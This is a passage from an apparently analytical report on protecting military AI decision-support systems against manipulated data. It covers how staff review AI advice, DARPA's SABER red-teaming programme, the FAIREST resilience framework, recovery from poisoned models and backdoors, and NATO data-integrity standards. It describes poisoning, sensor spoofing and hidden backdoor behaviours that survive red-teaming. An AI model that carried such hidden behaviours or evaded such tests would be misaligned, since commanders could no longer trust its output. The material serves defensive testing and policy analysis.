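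No public experiment appears to have tested whether experienced staff officers notice when an adversary has manipulated a picture of the situation built from several sources. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied what shapes trust in AI among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, not whether they notice manipulation. The existing results suggest that people can resist false advice when they see the evidence clearly and judge it themselves, which a commander cannot do when reading a summary of a thousand reports.

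### Which procedures are worth their cost?

**Showing sources and their age.** In the Israeli study, more detailed information eliminated the gap between approval of human and AI advice. This shows that detail makes people more willing to accept AI advice, but not that it helps them detect errors. If the enemy had staged the howitzer picture and the radio call, displaying both beside the recommendation could make the false target more convincing.

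A written explanation may do little to help staff judge an AI model's output. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI model. Adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change how often they followed wrong predictions or rejected right ones. An interface should therefore probably show staff the original picture and report, with their dates, before any machine-written account of them. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of showing the dates separately, but it is easy to do and addresses the kind of error that preceded the strike in Minab.

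Talbert recommends hiding the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, so that the score does not anchor it. In the West Point experiment, even the AI's advice was hidden until participants had answered. The cadets' low error rate is consistent with the idea that judging first helps, but every participant worked in that order, so the experiment can't show how much difference it made.

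The procedure also gives up much of the time the software saves, because somebody has to examine each item from scratch. A headquarters could reserve it for irreversible decisions and a random sample of the rest. Talbert also suggests a quicker check, in which the person authorising a strike states in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now. Talbert concedes that such steps can turn into rituals.

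A second analyst, like a second automatic check, adds little if they make the same mistakes as the first. The drone experiment suggests that people tend to do this when they see the same false cue, so a second analyst would probably help more if they worked from separate data.

Talbert wants the people who authorise a strike to be different from those who find the target, and US practice already tends to separate these roles. But both groups may still rely on the same information. For the howitzer, the second analyst should receive the thermal image or a patrol's report without the first analyst's conclusion. This takes more staff and sensors, so few headquarters could do it for every target.

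**Drills with planted errors.** None of these experiments measured whether practice with planted errors improves detection. Such practice could also make people too suspicious. In the Australian experiment, cadets who had been told to expect errors seem to have discounted correct labels too. In a drill with 100 recommendations, 10 of them false, a team that rejects everything catches all 10 but loses 90 sound ones. A team that catches 7 and wrongly rejects 5 is far more useful. Instructors should therefore score both missed errors and wrongly rejected recommendations.

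**Limits on tempo.** In the nine-country study, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. They had less time in those rounds, but the aircraft were also more heavily obscured, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Evidence from real operations is disputed. Press reports claimed that Israeli operators approved some of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong.

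Pressure for new targets tends to grow during a war. A former senior US military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks, forces have worked through their prepared list and start demanding new targets. A commander could cap approvals at the number of targets reviewers have time to check. Four people who each take ten minutes per target can review 24 an hour, and a 25th would wait instead of shortening everyone's review. Forces would need an exception for immediate self-defence. No published trial seems to have measured what such a limit prevents or what problems it causes.

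### When staff reject sound output

Two American accidents show that staff can trust software too much or too little. In 2003, Patriot missile crews in the Iraq war trusted automatic threat classifications over contradictory human observations, which Talbert says contributed to two friendly aircraft being shot down. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output and shot the plane down.

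Laboratory studies find both errors too. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect lies with help from a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right only 76% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all of the model's answers.

Kahn and colleagues report that West Point cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds, and members of the public did so in 45%. These figures probably exaggerate distrust. The researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, and the number of rounds suggests that they included people whose first answer was already right.

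An exposed deception could make such distrust worse. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of a system after it had failed, even if it was normally highly reliable. An enemy might therefore gain more from letting the staff discover a fake than from keeping it hidden. Suppose an AI-DSS classifies 90% of genuine reports correctly and the staff alone manage 75%. If the enemy adds 10 successful fakes to 1,000 genuine reports, staff who follow the system will make about 110 errors. If they discover one fake and stop using the system, they will make about 250 errors on the genuine reports alone.

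Commanders can limit this damage by telling staff exactly which data or software is suspect, such as one drone's pictures since Tuesday or one version of the classifier. Otherwise, staff have to either trust everything the system produces or ignore all of it.

### The dispute over human review and speed

Kunertova, who considers people the most vulnerable element of military AI, wants NATO to set standards for continuous AI training of commanders, operators and policymakers. Yet Kunertova also recommends authorising commanders in advance to act when time is short, to avoid paralysis. Those commanders would need the training most, because nobody above them would have time to correct a mistake.

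Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They also want operators to carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. The named person would have a strong reason to ask questions. But at 340 targets a day, each additional ten-minute stage adds about 57 hours of work a day. If the force doesn't provide enough people to do that work, the rule may lead to rushed approvals and leave the named person to take the blame.

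In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon emphasizes speed. It tells commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. That sentence is partly about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, which is separate from how long an officer should look at a target. The case for faster decisions is that a commander who waits may lose the chance to stop an attack, and soldiers or civilians may die.

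The US Air Force has some evidence for this case. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3, a later experiment in the same series, AI systems planned operations in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. These figures compare the best software with typical human performance, and Henley mentions no attempt to feed the software false data. After DASH 2, a general told Breaking Defense (2025) that the AI's errors had been subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and that people would have to keep checking.

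The same figures suggest that a force may not have to choose between speed and review. If software takes one minute to draft a plan and an officer spends nine minutes checking it, the plan is ready in about half the time people needed without the software. Talbert accepts machine speed for missile defence, where seconds matter, but wants deliberate strikes to remain slow enough for judgement. The hard cases lie in between, such as whether to strike a howitzer that may drive away in five minutes.

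Shereshevsky gives a reason to limit tempo even if the software makes no errors. A traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. Armed forces are allowed to attack lawful targets but don't have to, and limited capacity used to be one reason they held back. If software removes that limit, destruction could increase greatly even if every target is genuine.

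For a single recommendation, the disagreement can be written as a comparison. Review is worthwhile if

p × d × H > (1 − p) × r × M + D,

where p is the chance that the recommendation is false, d the chance that review catches a false one, and H the harm of acting on it. On the other side, r is the chance that review wrongly rejects a sound recommendation, M the harm of doing so, and D the harm caused by the delay.

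As an invented example, let p be 2%, H 100, r 5%, M 10 and D 0.2. If reviewers catch half of the false recommendations (d = 50%), review prevents 1.0 units of harm and causes 0.69. If they catch only 30%, it prevents 0.6 units, which is less than the harm it causes. The arguments for review and for speed therefore both depend on d, which nobody has publicly measured for military staff facing manipulated data.

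## How is resilience tested, and what happens when manipulation is found?

A force can test how well its filters, models and staff resist manipulation by asking a red team to try to mislead them. A red team is a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The force also has to test whether anyone notices a successful attack, how the headquarters works until it has a trustworthy system again, and how long that takes. Public programmes have done more to prepare for testing resistance than for testing recovery.

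### SABER

The Pentagon has established guidelines for testing cybersecurity under operational conditions, but nothing comparable for AI, according to DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). DARPA started SABER to build a red team for battlefield AI that can serve as an example for others. Researchers who attack an AI model in a laboratory often have its weights (its adjustable numbers) and full control over its input, so their results give only an upper limit on what an enemy could achieve.

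SABER consists of two exercises over 24 months.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | Ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain | Rotary-wing drone that flies reconnaissance or strike missions by itself |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal cameras, GPS, radar and lidar (laser ranging) | Cameras and possibly thermal cameras |
| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Lower the share of missions that succeed |
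| Months of the programme | 5–13 | 14–22 |

Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team begins with existing tools, to set a baseline. With new tools, it should then raise its effectiveness by 10%, 20% and finally 40% above that baseline. DARPA calculates effectiveness as

1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C),

where P is the share of normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack, and T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and reflect what matters most in the exercise.

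Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and P, T and C all start at 0.8. The effectiveness is then 1.25, and the final target is 1.75. The red team could reach that target by cutting time and cost from 0.8 to about 0.34, without slowing the vehicle any further. This would still be useful to know, because more enemies can afford a cheaper attack. But a buyer who wants to know how far an enemy can slow the vehicle should look only at P.

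The red team receives no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights in advance. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the experiments will compare several levels of access, from white-box (full knowledge of the model) through grey-box and black-box to hidden-box (almost no access). The comparison should help defenders decide what to protect, since guarding the model file is a good defence against an attack that works only with full access, but secrecy won't help much against one that needs hardly any.

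In February 2026, DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin won a contract worth up to $4.7 million the same month, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests.

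No results appear to be public yet. The contract database HigherGov dates Lockheed Martin's contract from February 2026 to January 2028. If the programme's schedule starts with the contract, the first exercise began around June 2026, and three of its four experiments were due by the end of November. Much of the work is classified, and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see the full results.

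### What carries over to decision support

SABER tests autonomous vehicles rather than software that advises commanders, but the two share many components. In the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, programme manager Bastian (2025) marks eight points where an adversary could attack, including the scene in front of the sensors, the sensors themselves, the link from sensor to database, the stored training data, the model and the data that the finished model receives. The drone picture of the howitzer passes through all eight. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that people who assess such systems had focused too much on the model and too little on everything around it.

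An AI-DSS that classifies pictures could use SABER's methods, and perhaps its findings about which attacks work outdoors. But the programme leaves out language models, so it will not test prompt injection, retrieval or misleading summaries. It also excludes cyberattacks on the defenders' command-and-control nodes.

Measuring success is harder for decision support, too. A vehicle's speed is easy to record, but a test of an AI-DSS has to establish whether officers made worse decisions, which requires exercises with real staff and known right answers. SABER comes closest to this by counting the effect on decisions by a person who supervises the vehicle. DARPA states that the programme covers vulnerability and not defence, although the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' developers. Even complete results might not show how quickly a staff would notice an attack or recover from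 it.

### What 100 failed attacks prove

Suppose a red team attacks the howitzer classifier 100 times and never succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^100. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%.

The upper 95% limit on the success rate is therefore about 3%. When no trial succeeds, a common way to estimate this limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

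| Successful attacks | Trials | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 4.7% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |

Even if each attempt has only a 3% chance of success, an enemy who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97^50).

The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the 100 trials consisted of 25 each of four kinds of attack, the 3% limit would hold for an enemy who mixed the four equally. But an enemy who knows which kind works best will use only that one, and 25 failed attacks of one kind give an upper limit of 11%. The test gives no limit for kinds of attack it didn't include.

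Trials also have to be independent. If the red team made ten attempts on each of ten days, and light and weather alone determined whether a day's attempts worked, the hundred attempts would count as only ten trials, and the upper limit would be 26%.

The assumption that repeated trials are independent is especially doubtful for AI agents, programs that choose their own steps, sources and tools. An agent may carry memory from one run to the next, and a small early difference can change every later step. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including independence. All eight hold less well for agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously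 and offer commanders options.

Testers also assume that they can specify the inputs. An agent that decides which sensors to consult may consult different ones when testers change the conditions, so testers can't easily tell whether the new conditions or the different sensors changed the result. To save time, testers also group similar cases and try one from each group. Richard and colleagues give the example of software that proposes two transfers, one moving a maintenance unit and the other removing the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack starts. A test that treats both as "unit reassignments" might try only the harmless one.

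Test results also go out of date. An agent that passes its own inferences from one watch to the next can change its behaviour while its software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend giving test evidence an expiry condition and an owner. They base these conclusions on published methods and the properties of agents, and did no experiments.

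They also argue that developers can support narrow claims better than broad ones. No test can establish that "the classifier is resilient". A useful claim would be that a red team without access to the model's weights tried 100 times to fool a named version of the classifier with printed panels, in daylight and at 200 to 800 metres, and failed every time. A commander could then see that the result does not cover fog, decoys or the next version.

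### Testing the whole response

FAIREST, a framework that Virginia Tech researchers developed for the Pentagon, covers what happens between a drop in performance and the system's repair. *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), a summary by SERC, the research network that ran the project, lists eight testable requirements. The table restates them as questions for a headquarters that is receiving false positions from one drone. The questions and figures are illustrative.

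| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Degradation detection | Does an alarm reach the staff within 30 minutes of the first false position? |
| Root cause attribution | Can they tell spoofing from a broken receiver? |
| Response | Does the software stop using that receiver's positions? |
| Evaluation | Are at least 85% of positions correct after the response? |
| Operator confidence | Do the staff distrust this drone's positions but keep using sound data? |
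| Operator readiness | Can the night shift switch to the fallback without a specialist? |
| Execution assurance | Do the logs confirm that every step took place? |
| Retesting | Does the repaired system withstand the same attack and variations on it? |

This is closer to the broad reading of resilience than a robustness score is, because a system and its users can pass or fail each requirement. The abstract of the technical report *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025) describes nine elements in three phases: resilience planning, resilient response and human-AI teaming. They don't form a fixed sequence.

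The researchers demonstrated the method in a simulation in which several agents crossed a minefield while visibility worsened. Agents with a FAIREST-based strategy encountered fewer mines than the degraded model did, but SERC's summary does not include the figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The comparison was also a weak test, since almost any sensible response should be better than continuing with a degraded model. Poor visibility also does not adapt to the defence as an enemy would. The researchers did not cover cyberattacks or settle what thresholds a system should have to meet, leaving both to future work. FAIREST is a good list of what to test, but there is little evidence so far about how well the tests work.

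### From a suspect feed to a working system

Suppose a patrol reports at 09:00 on Thursday that a field is empty where the AI-DSS shows a howitzer. The staff find that someone has been spoofing one drone's satellite navigation receiver.

The staff first isolate the feed. The software stops adding the drone's data to the knowledge base but keeps recording it in quarantine, because later data may help explain the attack. The staff also have to decide how much to isolate. Other drones with the same receiver may be affected, but grounding every drone would blind the headquarters, which may be what the enemy wants.

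Before anyone repairs or restarts the software, technicians copy the raw data, the logs and the exact versions of the models as evidence. If a language model used the positions, they also copy its instructions, the documents it retrieved and any memory it kept, since a restart could erase some of these.

The staff next need to find the decisions that relied on the false positions. Tracing the drone's data forward to every label, target entry and briefing that used it may take hours, so they should start with upcoming strikes and trace those back to their sources. If 20 strikes are due that day, they can check those 20 first and hold any that depend on the drone's data. They can then review strikes already carried out, and finally warn everyone who received a copy of the data. If a briefing has no links to its sources, the staff have to treat all of it as suspect.

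Meanwhile, the headquarters switches to a fallback, a rehearsed way of working that does not depend on the suspect system or data. If only one receiver is affected, analysts can use landmarks to locate the drone's pictures. If the whole AI-DSS is suspect, they may need to use an older version, separate software or paper maps. A backup that takes its position from the same satellite signal would still depend on suspect data.

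Falling back entirely on manual work will be slow. If 20 people with Maven do the work of 2,000 without it, those 20 would manage about 1% of their usual output by hand. The commander therefore has to decide beforehand which work continues. Warning of incoming attacks and protecting friendly units would probably come first, and most deliberate strikes could wait.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a civilian assessment catalogue, describes how to test whether an application switches to a fail-safe state when it detects a threat. Testers deliberately trigger the detection mechanisms and check that the switch happens. They include cases in which the system at first tolerates a fault but then has to switch. Many civilian products can safely stop, but a headquarters under attack has to keep working, so its test should also measure how long the switch takes and how much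 essential work the staff can still do.

To restore the knowledge base, technicians need a copy made before the manipulation began, which may be well before anyone discovered it. If the first false position arrived on Tuesday at 14:00, Wednesday's backup is contaminated. They can restore a copy from Tuesday at noon and then re-enter later data from the log. If 30,000 entries have arrived since, they would leave out the 400 that came from the drone and the 900 that drew on its data, and re-enter the other 28,700. If they don't know when the attack began, they have to start from an older copy and check more entries. They also have to restore an agent's memory to the same point, or the agent may put the false positions back into the knowledge base.

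The red team then repeats the attack on the restored system, varying the size and speed of the false movement in case the repair stops only the original attack. Testers also check how the system performs when it is not under attack, because a filter that rejects every unusual position would block the attacks but still be useless.

The system can return to use in stages. At first it runs beside the fallback, and staff compare the results without acting on the system's output. They might then use it for routine tasks, and finally for strikes. Each hour of delay adds to the loss in accuracy-hours, so a commander will be under pressure to skip some of these tests. Someone who is not responsible for the tempo of operations should therefore approve the system's return.

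### Why a model is harder to clean than a database

A database stores entries separately, so technicians can delete a false one and, with good records, whatever depends on it. By contrast, each example used to train a model slightly changes many of the model's numbers, and these changes affect what the model learns from every later example.

Subtracting the change a poisoned example made to a model may not undo its effect if training continued afterwards. For example, a hypothetical model might consist of a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. A poisoned example with the value 8 moves the number to 4, and two clean examples with the value 4 leave it there. Without the poisoned example, the clean examples would have moved the number to 2 and then to 3. Subtracting the 4 that the poisoned example added gives 0 instead of 3, because the later training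 had already removed part of the poison's effect.

The right correction is easy to calculate here, but a modern model has billions of interacting numbers, and no practical method can reliably remove one example's influence exactly. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the poisoned data, starting from a version that never learned from them. To do this, developers must know which examples were poisoned, have kept the rest, and be able to pay for the training. The repair would be cheaper with the voting models that Levine and Feizi proposed, because developers would retrain only the model that received the poisoned item.

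Training a model further on clean data is cheaper than retraining it from scratch, but it weakened a backdoor only slowly in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point to research in which hidden behaviours persisted despite standard safety measures, including red-teaming. Ordinary tests also cannot confirm that a repair worked if nobody knows what triggers the backdoor.

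A force that buys its model usually can't retrain it. It can go back to an earlier version that hasn't been manipulated, or switch to a model from another supplier. An older model will probably be worse at recognising recent equipment and camouflage, so the force should test the replacement before it is needed. Keeping a second model ready costs money in peacetime but saves time when the first becomes suspect.

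### Who has to test

The main American requirements come from the defence authorisation act for the fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1533, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), tells the defence secretary to set up a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The law sets these deadlines:

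- 1 June 2026: the team exists.
- 1 January 2027: the Pentagon has named lead organisations for different uses of AI.
- 1 June 2027: the team completes a standard framework for assessing models.
- 1 January 2028: the Pentagon has assessed all its major AI systems.

The last two dates leave only seven months to apply the finished framework to every major system. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 Pentagon users a year, supports military operations or other departmental functions, and affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven easily meets the first criterion, with more than 100,000 users, but a specialised targeting tool with 40 users would not count as major, however much harm its errors could do.

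The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and time periods for validation. The section does not mention fallback or recovery, although the team may add them.

Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025), the Pentagon had 180 days, or until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for its AI. The policy must cover threats such as model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing and monitoring systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The list of threats is not exhaustive, but it does not name data poisoning or spoofed sensors. A report to Congress on how well current practices work was due by 31 August 2026.

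The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that the act bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with waivers for some purposes. The act also directs the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI, according to Lawfare. Those standards matter to a headquarters whose AI-DSS takes in material that the agencies have already processed with their own software.

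The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise it for leaving out AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. In their view, policymakers have paid these systems little attention because of a mistaken assumption that human judgement is preserved if a person makes the final decision. The directive therefore covers a drone that selects a target by itself but not software that recommends the same target to a hurried officer.

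The experiments with false advice support their criticism of that assumption. But not all American rules share the directive's gap, since sections 1512 and 1533 also apply to AI-DSS. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to fund more testing now instead of waiting for the framework, and to stress-test AI-DSS in realistic simulations, including some with time pressure and a risk of escalation.

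Subcommittee proposals from May 2026, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would extend the Pentagon's policy to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. The updated policy would have to set requirements for testing, human involvement, records that auditors can check, and rapid revalidation.

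The same proposals would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including near misses, and protect people who report them in good faith. The programme would give investigators access to logs and model information. For incidents that need a Pentagon-wide response, officials would have to confirm that the fixes in a written plan were in place before allowing the system to stay in use. The Pentagon would also have to send Congress an annual unclassified report, which could improve the public record of failures. But the programme defines an incident mainly by what an AI system does, so staff might not report a forged feed that the software had processed correctly.

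The full House committee approved its bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). A Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The 2027 act had not become law by early December 2026, and Congress can change or drop committee proposals before the act becomes law.

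The United Kingdom relies more on internal policy. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from 2024, covers AI across defence, so it applies whether or not a system counts as an autonomous weapon. Richard and colleagues also cite the ministry's 2026 definition of test and evaluation, which is collecting and analysing evidence about a system to understand it, improve it, and assure that it is safe and fit for purpose. That is broader than SABER's task, which leaves improvement to others. Internal policy is easier to update than a statute when the technology changes, but also easier to relax. Section 1533 at least gives American legislators fixed dates on which to ask for results.

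## How can allies trust data they receive from one another?

An armed force can test its own sensors and models, but it also acts on data from allies whose equipment it may never see. Suppose a coastal radar in nation A detects a ship heading for a harbour where nation B is unloading ammunition. Software in A's operations centre combines the radar detections with the ship's own AIS broadcasts, which describe it as a cargo vessel. A then sends B a track, a regularly updated record of the ship's position, course, speed and identity.

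Ally B's AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) receives a track labelled "cargo vessel, confidence 0.9" and ranks the ship as a minor threat. But the radar measured only the ship's movement, and the ship itself reported its identity. B can't know this unless the track comes with a record of where its data came from.

As allies connect their systems, more decisions will depend on data they receive from one another. NATO's version of Maven already links command systems across the organisation, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

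### Standards for labelling and sharing data

NATO is moving towards data-centric security, in which a label on each piece of data determines who may open it. Under the older approach, access to a network gave access to the data on it. Three NATO standardisation agreements (STANAGs) each cover part of the new approach.

STANAG 4774 sets the format of confidentiality labels. A label from a 2025 exercise, reproduced by the military software company Isode (2026), marks a message as SECRET and releasable to Australia, and gives a creation date of April 2025 and a review date of April 2034. Software compares the label with a user's clearance before opening the message, but the label does not indicate whether the message is accurate.

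STANAG 4778 specifies how to bind the label to the data. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) covers bindings "of various types and strengths" but does not require a digital signature. Isode explains that a signature lets the receiver check that the label belongs to the data and that nobody has changed the data since it was signed. The signature usually identifies the originator too. If the binding is weaker, someone who can edit the file may be able to change the data or the label unnoticed.

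STANAG 5636 provides common metadata, such as who created a file and when, so that users can search for data across the alliance. NATO's *Data Centric Reference Architecture for the Alliance* (2025) is a blueprint under which each nation governs its own data but follows common standards. NATO lists identifying authoritative sources among the architecture's priorities. One ally could therefore look up which of another's systems is the official source for coastal tracks, but the ally that owns the system would still decide how it works.

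The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) developed a parallel standard, Allied Communications Publication 240 (ACP 240). It had diverged from NATO's standards, according to *Convergence of NATO & CCEB DCS Standards* (Kille, 2026). Early in 2026 the Five Eyes board responsible for it adopted NATO's rules for labelling and access control. Common rules for encryption and key management were still being planned in June. Kille heads Isode, which sells products based on these standards.

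ACP 240 is built around the Zero Trust Data Format, an encrypted container based on the open Trusted Data Format, according to the security company Virtru (2025). OpenTDF, the project that maintains the open format, says the container holds the encrypted data and a manifest with the access policy and the information needed to request a key. The owner can withdraw access after sending the file, and the key server can log every request. Cryptographic checks reveal changes to the policy or the contents. The open format also allows optional statements about the data, and the NATO version makes some of them mandatory, according to project documentation mirrored by Ecosyste.ms.

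A unit can create a container without a connection, but a receiver who doesn't yet have the key must reach a key server. If jamming cuts B's link, B may have A's track but be unable to read it.

| Standard | Main purpose | Contribution to integrity |
|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4774 | Records who may see the data | None by itself |
| STANAG 4778 | Binds labels and other metadata to the data | Reveals later changes, if the sender adds a signature |
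| STANAG 5636 | Helps users find data | Records basic facts about origin, but doesn't protect them |
| Reference architecture | Plans how nations share data | Calls for authoritative sources and metadata |
| ACP 240 | Sets common access rules for Five Eyes and other allies | Depends on the binding and format in use |
| Zero Trust Data Format | Encrypts data and controls access to the key | Reveals changes to the contents or the policy |

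These standards mainly control access. Any integrity protection they provide begins when the sender seals the data, so B would receive the ship's false description of itself intact. Jenniffer Minks, a senior communications official on the US Joint Staff, said in AFCEA's *What the J6 Wants You To Know* (2026) that if allies get data and its security right, they need not worry about how effective AI will be in a coalition. That overstates what ACP 240 can do, since it can stop an enemy from reading the track but not from misleading A's sensors.

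### What the Data Quality Framework can detect

NATO's Data Quality Framework, published in August 2025, deals with the content of the data. One of its aims is to supply reliable data for training and using AI. It has seven dimensions of quality, and each organisation chooses its own indicators to measure them. The examples in the table apply the dimensions to ship tracks.

| Dimension | Poor quality it could reveal | Falsification it could reveal |
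|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: values represent the real object | A misaligned radar | A false position, if B has an independent measurement |
| Completeness: all necessary data are present | A missing course | Deleted tracks, if B knows how many to expect |
| Consistency: values don't contradict each other | One ship under two names | One ship in two places |
| Uniqueness: no duplicates | A track that arrives twice | Plain copies that pose as separate reports |
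| Timeliness: data are current | A ten-minute delay | An old track sent again, if its time is genuine |
| Validity: data follow standards and rules | A course of 400 degrees | A crude forgery |
| Granularity: the level of detail or rounding | A position rounded to the nearest kilometre | Very little |

Checking accuracy and consistency gives B the best chance of detecting a forgery, but only if B compares the track with something the forger didn't control. The other dimensions mostly measure how tidy the data is, and forged data can be tidier than real radar data. For example, if a radar misses 5 of 100 updates while a real ship passes behind an island, the ship's track is 95% complete, but a forger can supply all 100 updates for an invented ship, on time and in the right format.

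The framework also relies on provenance, quality metadata and lineage, a record of how the data moved and changed. For the ship, provenance would list the radar and the AIS receiver, and lineage would show when A's software merged their reports. Quality metadata can include a score or description for each of the seven dimensions. B's staff can use it to judge whether the track is good enough for their purpose, since a track that is adequate for routing a supply convoy may be too imprecise for firing a missile.

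However, A assigns those scores itself. An intruder in A's operations centre could forge them along with the track, and if A doesn't know about the spoofing, it would give false data high scores.

The framework mentions anomaly detection as one possible tool and requires organisations to look for the root causes of quality problems, but it does not discuss deliberate falsification. Staff could add hostile action to the causes they consider, but they would need different tests, because an adversary, unlike a faulty radar, can tailor false data to meet the quality threshold. The framework is better suited to failures like the outdated record behind the Minab strike, which a timeliness check might have flagged. NATO's Data Strategy, approved in February 2025, is more ambitious. One of its principles is that users and systems can assess the integrity of data, which the seven quality scores only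 partly achieve.

### From A's radar to B's AI-DSS

Suppose A's radar measures the ship's position at 14:02. The ship is 40 km away and moving at 14 knots. A's software merges the measurement with AIS, adds a label that allows release to B, and signs the track.

The track then reaches a gateway between the two networks. According to *Market Survey* (2024), from NATO's communications agency, NCIA, guard software in a NATO gateway checks that labels are valid and that release rules permit the transfer, and filters look for malicious files. The planned process also includes an officer who checks the quality and relevance of material submitted to a shared catalogue. The automatic checks would pass a correctly labelled track of a ship that didn't exist.

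The gateway may also have to change the track. Isode describes software that converts labels from one nation's policy to another's, or into older formats. If A's signature covers the label, the conversion invalidates the signature, just as compressing a photo invalidates the camera's signature. The gateway can sign the new version, but B then has to trust the gateway about what A sent. If the gateway also forwarded A's original, or at least its hash and signature, B or an investigator could check the conversion later.

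The track arrives at 14:09. B can use the following fields to verify, discount or reject it.

| Field | Value in the example | What B can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A's operations centre, countersigned by the gateway | Quarantine the track if the check fails |
| Source nation and releasing system | A, coastal surveillance | Reject the track if this system may not release tracks |
| Time of measurement | 14:02 | Discount the position for age; reject a repeated old report |
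| Report type | Merged track, not a single radar detection | Ask for the radar detections before a strike |
| Lineage | Position from radar and AIS, identity from AIS alone | Accept the position, discount the identity |
| Estimated error | 210 m | Check whether B's own radar agrees within the combined error |
| Confidentiality label | SECRET, releasable to B | Decide who may see the track |

The time matters because a ship at 14 knots covers about 3 km in seven minutes (14 × 7/60 = 1.6 nautical miles). If B's software treated the time the data arrived as the time of measurement, it would place the ship about 3 km from its real position, or 14 times the stated error.

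The lineage is even more important because it shows that A's identification relies on the ship's own AIS broadcasts. B's receivers have also picked up those broadcasts, and its AI-DSS could otherwise count them as independent confirmation. Knowing the source, B can count them once and send a patrol aircraft to look at the ship. Lineage would also expose a fake ship that exists only in AIS, because the record would include no radar detection.

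Military formats can record most of this information, though no single format records all of it. *STANAG5527 NFFI14*, a format for reporting the positions of friendly forces, includes the source nation, releasing system, transmitting device and time. The *Asterix specification*, for surveillance sensors, identifies the sensor and distinguishes individual detections from tracks. The contents list for the 2014 edition of STANAG 4676, NATO's standard for exchanging tracks, includes a section on implementing a "Lineage Class" (NATO, 2014). A commercial product based on that standard records the processing chain and each contributing source, with its collection time and confidence, according to Knogin's *STANAG 4676 Track Registry*.

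A lineage field helps only if A fills it in and the gateway preserves it. If A omits the lineage or the gateway removes it, B should treat A's track and B's own AIS data as dependent and combine them with a cautious method such as covariance intersection.

### Protecting the source without hiding the evidence

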